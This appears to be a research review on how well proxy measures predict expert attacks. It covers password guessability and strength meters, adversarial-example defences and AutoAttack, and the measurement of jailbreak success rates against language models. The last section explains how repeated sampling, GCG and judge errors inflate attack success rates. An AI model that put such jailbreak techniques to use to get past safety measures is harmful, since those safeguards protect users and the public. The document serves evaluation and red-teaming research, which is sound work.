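### Rules and entropy

Older proxies look only at a password's form. The most popular, according to *Online Password Guessability via Multi-Dimensional Rank Estimation* (2019), count its lower-case letters, upper-case letters, digits and symbols. Others estimate its *entropy*, the number of yes-or-no choices that went into it. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) gives the upper limit for a password of $c$ characters drawn from an alphabet of $\alpha$ symbols:

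$$E=\log_2(\alpha^c)=c\log_2\alpha.$$

The password "P@ssw0rd!" has nine characters, and a standard keyboard has 95 to choose from. Its entropy by this formula is 59 bits, which corresponds to about $6\times10^{17}$ possible passwords. Yet in a 2015 experiment, the free cracking program John the Ripper found it on the 801st guess, counting only guesses that met the password rules. The formula holds for characters chosen at random, but people choose words and disguise them in predictable ways.

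In 2006 the US standards agency NIST tried to allow for this with a system of bonuses, such as 6 bits for a rule requiring both capitals and non-letters. NIST has since dropped the system, but *No Single Silver Bullet* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2023) notes that most high-profile services still rate passwords in a similar way.

### Four programs and a professional firm

A guess number comes from an actual or simulated attack, but it is still a proxy because a real attacker may have better tools than the researcher. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, were the first to compare guess numbers with the results of professional crackers. They hired KoreLogic, a security firm that recovers passwords for large companies and runs a well-known cracking contest.

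Paid online workers had created the passwords under various rules in earlier studies. Leaked passwords would have spoiled the test because KoreLogic's analysts had probably seen every major leak. As a check, the researchers also ran the automated attacks on 30,000 leaked passwords, and the results were similar to those for the comparable study passwords.

They used four programs. John the Ripper and Hashcat, both popular with real attackers, alter each word in a list using *mangling rules*, such as adding digits or swapping letters for symbols. A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG) learns common structures, such as six letters followed by two digits. A *Markov model* predicts each character from the five before it. All four used the same 19.4 million leaked passwords and dictionary words. The largest budgets were around $10^{14}$ guesses, but the Markov model was so slow that it made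 only about $10^{10}$ on the easiest set and fewer on the rest.

KoreLogic made more than $10^{14}$ guesses per set, using wordlists and rules that it had refined over ten years. Because companies rarely require very long passwords, the researchers let KoreLogic's analysts study half of each set of long passwords and tested them on the other half. An analyst wrote new rules for each set before the attack and again after $10^{13}$ guesses, based on the passwords the firm had cracked by then.

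| Set | Requirement | Passwords | Tuned Hashcat | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 or more characters | 3,062 | 60–70% | did not attack |
| Complex | 8 or more, all four character types, no dictionary word | 3,000 | 30% | 44% |
| LongBasic | 16 or more characters | 2,054 | over 20% | 33% |
| LongComplex | 12 or more, at least three character types | 990 | 20% | 33% |

The percentages are shares of passwords cracked. The professionals' figures are for $10^{14}$ guesses. Hashcat's figures are for $10^{12}$ guesses on the Basic set and roughly $10^{13}$ or somewhat more on the others. KoreLogic skipped the Basic set because the programs could already crack most of it.

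### Default settings, tuned settings and the minimum

The share of passwords each tool cracked depended heavily on its settings. Hashcat has no official default rules, but with the set that people usually treat as the default, it cracked about 2% of the Complex passwords before running out of guesses. With rules from a professional password auditor, it cracked 30%. John the Ripper cracked under 3% with its stock rules and 29% with about 5,000 added rules that KoreLogic had published for its contest. A researcher who relied on either default would have missed more than nine in ten of the Complex passwords that the professionals cracked. Ur and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that used such untuned configurations.

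Because even a well-tuned program did worse than the professionals, the researchers gave each password the lowest guess number that any of the four tuned programs achieved. By this measure, just under $10^{11}$ guesses were enough to crack 30% of the Complex passwords, whereas John the Ripper alone needed almost $10^{12}$ and Hashcat more than $10^{13}$. After $10^{13}$ guesses the share was above 40%, close to the 44% that KoreLogic reached with ten times as many. At equal numbers of guesses, the professionals never did much better than the minimum and often did worse, so the minimum tends to underestimate a password's strength against them, which is safer for a defender than overestimating it.

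Three invented passwords and three invented programs show how the minimum works. The entries are guess numbers.

| Password | Program A | Program B | Program C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | $10^{12}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| L | $10^{8}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{7}$ | $10^{7}$ |
| M | $10^{10}$ | $10^{13}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{10}$ |

K is the strongest of the three passwords by program A's figures but the weakest by the minimum, because program B reaches it after 10,000 guesses. Program B alone gives the same order as the minimum, but it makes L and M look a thousand times stronger than they are. Within $10^9$ guesses, each program alone cracks one of the three passwords, while two count as cracked by the minimum.

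Taking the minimum slightly overstates the attacker's ability, because a real attacker doesn't know in advance which program will guess each password soonest. Running all three side by side could take up to three times as many guesses, but this difference is small when guess numbers differ by factors of thousands. If the programs are all badly tuned, the minimum still makes passwords look too strong, but adding a program can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Researchers pool automated attacks on language models for much the same reason.

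### What the professionals did differently

Ur and colleagues describe the minimum as a cautious estimate up to at least $10^{14}$ guesses, but there is less evidence for this beyond $10^{13}$. Hashcat was the only automated tool to get past that point on every set. KoreLogic's analyst also wrote the second batch of rules at that point, and the firm's success then jumped on all three sets. On LongComplex, the firm went from cracking very few passwords at $10^{13}$ guesses to about a third at $10^{14}$. Hashcat kept finding passwords but had no comparable jump.

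To find the source of the professionals' advantage, a side experiment on 4,239 other Complex passwords restricted what KoreLogic could use. KoreLogic's private mangling rules mattered far more than its private wordlists, and the rules that analysts wrote during the attack had a large, immediate effect. None of the four programs could revise its rules in this way. With a larger budget, an adaptive attacker might well have done much better than the automated minimum.

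### Whole sets and single passwords

The choice of program made little difference to comparisons of password policies. After trillions of guesses, LongComplex passwords proved harder to crack than Complex ones for Hashcat, John the Ripper and the PCFG, as they did for the professionals.

The programs' guess numbers differed much more for individual passwords. Among the passwords that John the Ripper or the PCFG guessed, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten between the two, and a few differed by more than $10^{12}$. The PCFG never guessed "P@ssw0rd!" because it splits a password wherever the character type changes, which breaks up the word. It found "Abc@1993" after 48,670 guesses, but John the Ripper never found it.

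These differences can reverse a research finding. The PCFG cracked more of the Basic passwords with two character types than of those with one (86% versus 78%), but the Markov model cracked fewer (52% versus 63%). Taking the minimum removes the worst errors about single passwords. However, the minimum matched KoreLogic in the share of each set cracked, which is weaker evidence that it identifies the same passwords as a professional would.

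### Testing strength meters

The strength meter on a sign-up form has to respond immediately, so it can't run trillions of guesses. It applies rules or estimates the guess number with a compact model. Its score is therefore a proxy for the guess number, which is itself a proxy for resistance to real attacks. In *On the Accuracy of Password Strength Meters*, Golla and Dürmuth (2018) looked for a sound way to compare meters. According to Wang and colleagues, Golla and Dürmuth considered 19 weighted measures of agreement, chose a weighted form of Spearman's rank correlation and applied it to 45 meters on three English-language password sets.

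The standard in this method is an ideal meter that ranks passwords by how many people use them. An online attacker with few attempts does best to try the most common passwords first, so the most common are the weakest. If $x_i$ is a password's rank on the ideal meter, $y_i$ its rank on the meter under test and $w_i$ the number of people who use it, the weighted correlation is

$$\rho_w=\frac{\sum w_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum w_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum w_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

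where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are weighted means. The weights make an error about "123456" count for more than an error about a password that ten people use, since it exposes more accounts.

Wang and colleagues applied the same measure to 12 meters, using passwords from 14 leaks at English and Chinese sites. For the most common passwords of all, most meters had correlations near 1. The most accurate meter was fuzzyPSM, which first author Ding Wang had helped to design. Its correlation stayed above 0.5 across a site's 10,000 most common passwords. The second most accurate was zxcvbn, which Dropbox uses, and simple rule-based meters usually did worst.

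Other tests have given much lower figures. *Interpretable Probabilistic Password Strength Meters via Deep Learning* (2020) reports weighted correlations between 0.15 and 0.22 for the meters it compared on one leak. Rare passwords may explain much of the gap, because frequency cannot rank passwords that only one person uses. Wang and colleagues restricted their online test to passwords with at least ten users.

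For offline attacks, they instead measured how much a meter's scores differed between cracked and uncracked passwords, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where higher is better. The best meter depended on the attack. On LinkedIn passwords, a meter built on a Markov model had a divergence of 6.95 against a Markov attack and 1.12 against a dictionary attack. The first figure is partly circular because the meter and the attack use the same kind of model.

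Language also made a large difference to the estimates. The password "woaini1314", which means "I love you forever" in Chinese, was the 18th most common at one Chinese site. The standard zxcvbn estimated that it would take 85 million guesses to crack, but the estimate was 63 with Chinese dictionaries installed.

Several studies have tested password strength meters against cracking attacks. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Password Strength Meters using Off-The-Shelf Guessing Attacks*, Pereira, Ferreira and Mendes ran five attack tools on 60,000 leaked passwords and cracked a significant share of those that 13 meters had rated strong. *Improving Users' Passwords with DPAR* (2024) tested a meter called PESrank on 598 passwords by submitting their hashes to three online lookup services. Each additional bit of estimated strength multiplied the odds of a match by 0.76, so ten additional bits divided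 them by about 15. The reported pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.91. That is surprisingly high if it describes individual passwords, because at this rate it takes about 16 additional bits to lower the chance of a match from 90% to 10%.

More recent work counts *unsafe errors*, which are passwords that a meter rates as strong but that can be guessed quickly. *MoPE* (2025) compared two neural-network meters of equal size on 100,000 leaked passwords, with $10^{14}$ guesses as the threshold for "strong", and found fewer unsafe errors in its own meter. The measures vary because researchers have not agreed on one, and *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) concluded that the field still had no sound metric for a meter's accuracy. Because these later tests used password frequencies, lookup services or cracking software as the standard, the comparison with KoreLogic remains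 the main evidence about professionals.

### Why the proxy worked, and where it fails

Password cracking is unusually well suited to this kind of validation. Attacking a stolen hash doesn't change it, so KoreLogic and the programs faced identical targets. Attacks are also easy to repeat, since Hashcat made $10^{15}$ guesses in three days on a graphics card worth about 500 dollars. A guess succeeds only if its hash matches the stolen one, so nobody has to judge the result. The researchers could also hire working professionals, whereas the code-complexity experiments relied on students. The professionals used John the Ripper and Hashcat themselves, so the proxy closely resembled the attack it was meant to predict.

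Guess numbers don't account for the time it takes to produce and test each guess. The Markov model needed three days on a 10,000-dollar server to produce $10^{10}$ guesses, a hundred-thousandth of Hashcat's total. If the site uses a fast hash, Hashcat cracks more passwords in the same time, even though more of its guesses are wrong. When the hash is deliberately slow, hashing takes up most of the time, so a program that makes better guesses is worth using even if it generates them slowly.

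The proxy is least reliable when the attacker knows something about the victim. All these guess numbers describe *trawling* attacks, which aim to crack as many accounts as possible and treat every user alike. A relative might need only twenty guesses to find a password made from a pet's name and a wedding date, even if $10^{14}$ general guesses would miss it. If the user chose the same password for another site that has since leaked it, an attacker may need only one guess. A meter could account for this only if the site held its users' personal details and their leaked passwords from elsewhere, which Wang and colleagues consider highly controversial. The guess number doesn't affect the outcome of phishing, where the victim types the password into a fake login page.

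## Robustness estimates for image classifiers

The strongest attackers of image classifiers are researchers who take one defence at a time, read its paper and code, and design an attack for it by hand. Professional password crackers, by contrast, run much the same programs as the researchers who simulate them. In several cases, the researchers attacking image classifiers found that a published robustness figure was 50 percentage points too high. Most of these attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and the defences they broke are now obsolete, but they allow unusually direct comparisons between a measure and an expert attack.

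### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck". An *adversarial example* is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each pixel value by at most a set amount $\varepsilon$. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$ and a classifier $f$, it is

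$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

The minimum is 1 if the answer stays correct under every permitted change $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so a colour value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 may become anything from 112 to 128. The usual threat model is *white-box*, meaning that the attacker has the network's parameters and knows how the defence works.

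Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers search for one that makes the classifier fail. The most common method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It computes the *gradient*, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest, moves the image a small step that way, trims any change beyond the limit, and repeats. If the search fails, the image counts as safe, even if a better search would have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high for the images tested, but not too low.

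### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a measure that doesn't depend on any attack. Attacks cannot establish a size below which no change to an image alters its classification, so the score estimates that size for a single image.

The calculation starts with the *margin*, which is the network's score for its predicted class, $c$, minus its score for another class, $j$. The network switches to $j$ once the margin falls below zero. The *local Lipschitz constant* is the fastest rate at which the margin can change near the image, so dividing the margin by this constant gives a distance within which the network cannot switch to $j$.

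The constant is hard to find because it is a maximum over a vast number of possible images. Weng and colleagues picked 1,024 random points within a radius $R$ of the image, computed the gradient of the margin at each, and kept the length of the longest. They did this 500 times. Even the largest of the 500 values probably falls short of the true maximum, so they fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value theory that has an upper end-point, and used the end-point as their estimate $\hat L$. The score is

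$$\text{CLEVER}=\min\left(\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{\hat L},\;R\right),$$

where $x_0$ is the original image and $f_c$ and $f_j$ are the network's scores for the two classes. With a margin of 3, an estimate $\hat L$ of 12 and a radius of 5, the CLEVER score is 3/12, or 0.25. To cover attacks that aim for any wrong class, the researcher repeats the calculation for each one and takes the lowest result.

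These settings require 512,000 gradients per image and target class, while the main attack in the same paper ran for 1,000 or 2,000 iterations. CLEVER therefore saves expert effort but not computation. A sound score would also remain valid if someone invented a better attack.

Weng and colleagues compared the score with attacks on 11 networks. The table covers the eight smaller ones, four trained on the MNIST handwritten digits and four on CIFAR-10. The attack column gives the average size of the changes that fooled the network, as found by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack method, then among the strongest.

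| Network | Change found by attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| Digits, seven layers | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| Digits, seven layers, defence A | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| Digits, seven layers, defence B | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers, defence A | 0.285 | 0.130 |
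| CIFAR-10, seven layers, defence B | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Defence A is defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, and defence B caps the signals inside the network. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.90 across all eight networks, but much of that comes from the large difference between the two collections. The correlation is 0.8 among the four CIFAR-10 networks and only 0.4 among the four digit networks. With four networks, even perfect agreement would not be significant at the 5% level.

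The CLEVER scores for single images were less reliable on Inception-v3, a network for full-sized photographs, than on the other two larger networks. The attack succeeded with a smaller change than the score for up to 25% of images on Inception-v3, compared with at most 4% on the other two. Weng and colleagues report that the differences between the change and the score on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

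### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample is an ordinary, undefended network with an added step that rounds every pixel value to one of about 256 levels. Digital images normally have only 256 levels per colour, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But the rounded value stays constant between one level and the next, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. The estimate $\hat L$ is then zero too, and the CLEVER score rises to its maximum, $R$.

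CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, random sampling will almost never land on one.

*Gradient masking* occurs when a defence, deliberately or accidentally, makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For instance, rounding in computer arithmetic can turn very small gradients into zeros, and CLEVER does not detect this. Gradient-based attacks fail for the same reason, so their results can agree closely with CLEVER's even when both are wrong.

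Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score was meant for designers, who know what their network does to an image. A designer can keep the rounding step when running the network but skip it when computing gradients, a technique other researchers had just developed for attacks. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs and random target classes. The average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither masking defence still raised it.

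The reply covers gradient masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that users might get reasonable estimates in that case, and his point about unnoticed numerical errors still stands. The remedy also requires someone to find the part of the network that spoils the gradients, which is much of an expert attacker's work.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Weng and colleagues borrowed the technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

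Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 newer defences and broke them all (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The table gives robust accuracies from both studies.

| Defence | Images | Published | After expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
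| k-Winners-Take-All plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

The designers of the first defence had called it "computationally impossible" to mount a stronger attack that took more of the random choices into account. Athalye and colleagues did so by averaging gradients over those choices.

*Adversarial training*, in the last row, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it. Adding thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, appeared to raise accuracy from 47% to 80% but actually lowered it to 30%. Ranking the two defences by their published figures therefore gives the wrong order.

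According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the 13 defences they examined still failed, often because the designers had tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in the testing of language-model defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed.

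The attack by Tramèr and colleagues on k-Winners-Take-All shows what the experts added. This defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch which signals are kept. The original evaluation had run attacks for 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, which seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the error around a few images and saw a jagged series of plateaus, where the gradient gives no information about the error beyond the plateau's edge. Their final attack averaged over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps, which required two million gradients per image.

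Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that take less effort to check. One is that an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access, and another is that allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker. Other researchers began to assume that a defence with none of the five signs was free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that the list does not justify this conclusion because it misses some cases. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a search for a numerical measure of masking, so that researchers would not have to design a new attack whenever they suspected it.

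### AutoAttack as a stand-in for the expert

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it in the same way. All settings are fixed in advance. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, much as the password researchers took the lowest guess number from several programs.

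Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that required much more computation.

For the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8/255, the rank correlation between published and AutoAttack accuracy is only 0.38. Most of the disagreement comes from five models that were among the eight with the highest published scores but finished in the bottom ten under AutoAttack. Among the other 20, the correlation is 0.94. The published figures thus put most of the models in roughly the right order, but the errors were concentrated near the top, where someone looking for the most robust model would choose.

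AutoAttack itself can fall well short of an expert. For k-Winners-Take-All, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper's evaluation | 52.4% |
| PGD version 1 | 39.99% |
| PGD version 2 | 32.34% |
| Smallest-change attack | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.50% |
| Expert attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 0.16% |

The smallest-change attack left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so it failed on every image. The two research groups may have tested separately trained copies of the model, but that is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. AutoAttack correctly ranked k-Winners-Take-All far below a network with adversarial training alone, for which it measured 44%. The published figures had ranked k-Winners-Take-All above that network. But AutoAttack's 18.50% for k-Winners-Take-All was badly wrong as a forecast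 of what an expert would achieve.

### RobustBench and its restrictions

*RobustBench* (2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard, which had more than 120 evaluations by the following year. It excludes networks that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each image. These are largely the designs in which Athalye and colleagues had found obfuscated gradients. In documentation reproduced on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the developers argue that robustness can be estimated accurately "mostly without adaptive attacks" if the benchmark restricts the models it accepts. Under these rules, AutoAttack is a proxy for expert attacks on a narrower class of models, and k-Winners-Take-All does not count against it if the rules exclude such designs.

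The developers also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly because designers might otherwise tune their defences to resist AutoAttack alone. The leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest known accuracy for each defence, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The second figure is lower when another attack has beaten AutoAttack, but the two can be equal either because experts tried and failed or because none tried. The share of entries with a lower second figure is therefore only a minimum for how often experts could beat AutoAttack.

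RobustBench and AutoAttack remain standard in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which studies whether attackers can recover a network's training data, measured each network's robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

### AI agents as attackers

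Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each needs tuning to its defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could create these attacks. They gave AI agents a defence's description and code and asked for a program that produces adversarial examples against it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The test needs no human judge, because a program can measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

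An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Judging the agents by the exercises would therefore overestimate what they could do and rank these two in the wrong order. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

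These models are several generations old by late 2026, and current agents may do considerably better. If an agent could match the experts on real research code, designers could use it to attack each new defence individually before publication, and the convenience of AutoAttack's fixed settings would matter much less.

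## What an attack success rate measures

For an image classifier, the limit on the attack is a number, and a program can check whether the classifier named the right class. Researchers who attack language models have no agreed list of requests that a model should refuse, no natural limit on how an attacker may phrase them, and often no quick way to tell whether an answer would help anyone do harm. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on several choices that the percentage doesn't show.

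To measure an ASR, researchers choose a set of harmful requests, often from a published collection, and an attack that disguises each one. They decide how many disguised versions to send and how many answers to collect. They also choose the model's settings, such as its *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. A judge labels the answers, and a combining rule turns the labels into one verdict per request. With $n$ requests and $K$ answers to each, a common rule is

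$$\text{ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\le K}J(q_i,y_{ik}),$$

where $y_{ik}$ is the $k$-th answer to request $q_i$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge counts that answer as a success and 0 if not.

Published rates often differ in several of these choices at once. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attacks with reported rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The first rate is for GPT-4 on one set of requests, and the second is for GPT-4o on another set with a different procedure, so the gap doesn't show which attack is stronger.

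### Counting the best of many tries

Under the rule above, a single success among the $K$ answers is enough. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives:

| Tries per request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

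The attack is no better in the last row than in the first.

The number of tries can also change which of two models has the lower ASR. Suppose model A always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and always refuses the other 80, while model B has a 1% chance of complying each time it gets any of the 100 requests. With one answer per request, A has an ASR of 20% and B has 1%. With 392 answers per request, A still has 20% but B has about 98%, so which model is safer depends on how many times an attacker can ask.

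Researchers also differ in how they combine results from several attack prompts. Suppose five prompts each work on a different two of ten requests. The ASR is 100% if the attacker may use a different prompt for each request, but 20% if the researcher reports the best single prompt across all ten. Papers have reported both measures as "Top-1" ASR.

### When two rates can be compared

The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues audited in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They argue that an ASR, much like the survival rate in a drug trial, is an estimate of a probability, in this case the probability that an attack achieves a harmful goal, given a definition of success, a population of goals and a set of rules for the attacker. On this view, researchers can compare two ASRs if two conditions hold. The first, *conceptual coherence*,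 is that comparing the two underlying probabilities would answer the question at hand. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each ASR measures its own probability accurately.

A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. The study reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to construct a string of text. Huang and colleagues' attack collected eight answers under each of 49 model settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got only one answer per request, although it had produced 500 candidate strings. A fairer test would have given GCG credit for the best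 of 392 of those candidates.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request under each setting. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which was enough to make at least one success likely in 49 tries. Much of the attack's apparent power therefore came from asking repeatedly.

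Chouldechova and colleagues also examined Junjie Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which tried each jailbreak about 50 times but the undisguised requests only once. When Chouldechova's team gave a Llama 2 model the undisguised requests 50 times at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of these jailbreaks did no better than repeating the undisguised requests.

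The same study fails the second condition because many of its 160 "harmful" requests are harmless. One is "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, clearly not in two, and arguably in seven. Several of the ten only ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden. On the full set, models complied with 31% to 52% of the undisguised requests. A model will look more robust on such a set if it refuses harmless questions.

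These audits cover a few well-known papers that illustrate the argument, so they don't show how common the faults are. Chouldechova and colleagues add that readers often can't check for them, because papers tend to define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the published code.

### How a judge's errors reverse an order

Even with good requests and equal numbers of tries, the judge can spoil the comparison. Let $\alpha$ be a model's true ASR for single answers, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

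$$E[\text{ASR}]=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every model, and $t$ is larger than $f$, the judge's errors shrink the differences between models but don't change their order. The order can change when the judge's error rates differ from model to model. In an invented example, attackers try 100 requests against each of two models, A and B. Model B often discusses a dangerous topic at length without giving any real help, and the judge mistakes some of these answers for compliance.

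| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 10 |
| Real successes flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Failures flagged by mistake | 2 of 80 | 18 of 90 |
| Measured ASR | 20% | 27% |

B is twice as robust as A but appears weaker. Solving the equation for $\alpha$ gives the correction $\alpha=(\text{ASR}-f)/(t-f)$. For B, this gives $(0.27-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)$, or 10%, which is the correct value. But the correction requires B's own error rates, so the researcher needs people to label a sample of B's answers.

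A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes bias a comparison between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

In at least one published result, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues scored an attack on two Anthropic models with two judges. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. The reversal alone doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

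Best-of-$K$ counting makes false positives far more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, then a request that gets 50 answers, all harmless, has a 64% chance of counting as a successful attack.

### Judges compared with human labels

Many studies take their requests or their judge from one of three benchmarks, all published in 2024. HarmBench has a standard set of harmful requests and a classifier trained to label the answers. JailbreakBench fixes the requests, threat models and settings, publishes its attack prompts, and uses a language model to label each answer safe or unsafe. StrongREJECT responds to a weakness of such yes-or-no labels, which is that a model can avoid refusing and still give little useful help. Its judge rates an answer's specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5, and the score is

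$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 and 5 scores 0.875, and any refusal scores 0.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's classifier and three small general-purpose language models on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. Three people labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. Gao reports precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the judge flags). These figures imply that the majority labelled 270 of the answers harmful. The rates below are calculated from that count and Gao's figures.

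| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same answers ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. But the three language models used as judges were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger judges may miss much less.

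Because the classifier flags too many answers, Gao suggests multiplying the ASR by the classifier's precision, 0.835. On these answers, that gives 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful. If the classifier had the same error rates on a robust model with a true ASR of 5%, the measured ASR would be about 20%, and the correction would lower it only to 17%. The formula with $t$ and $f$ doesn't have this problem.

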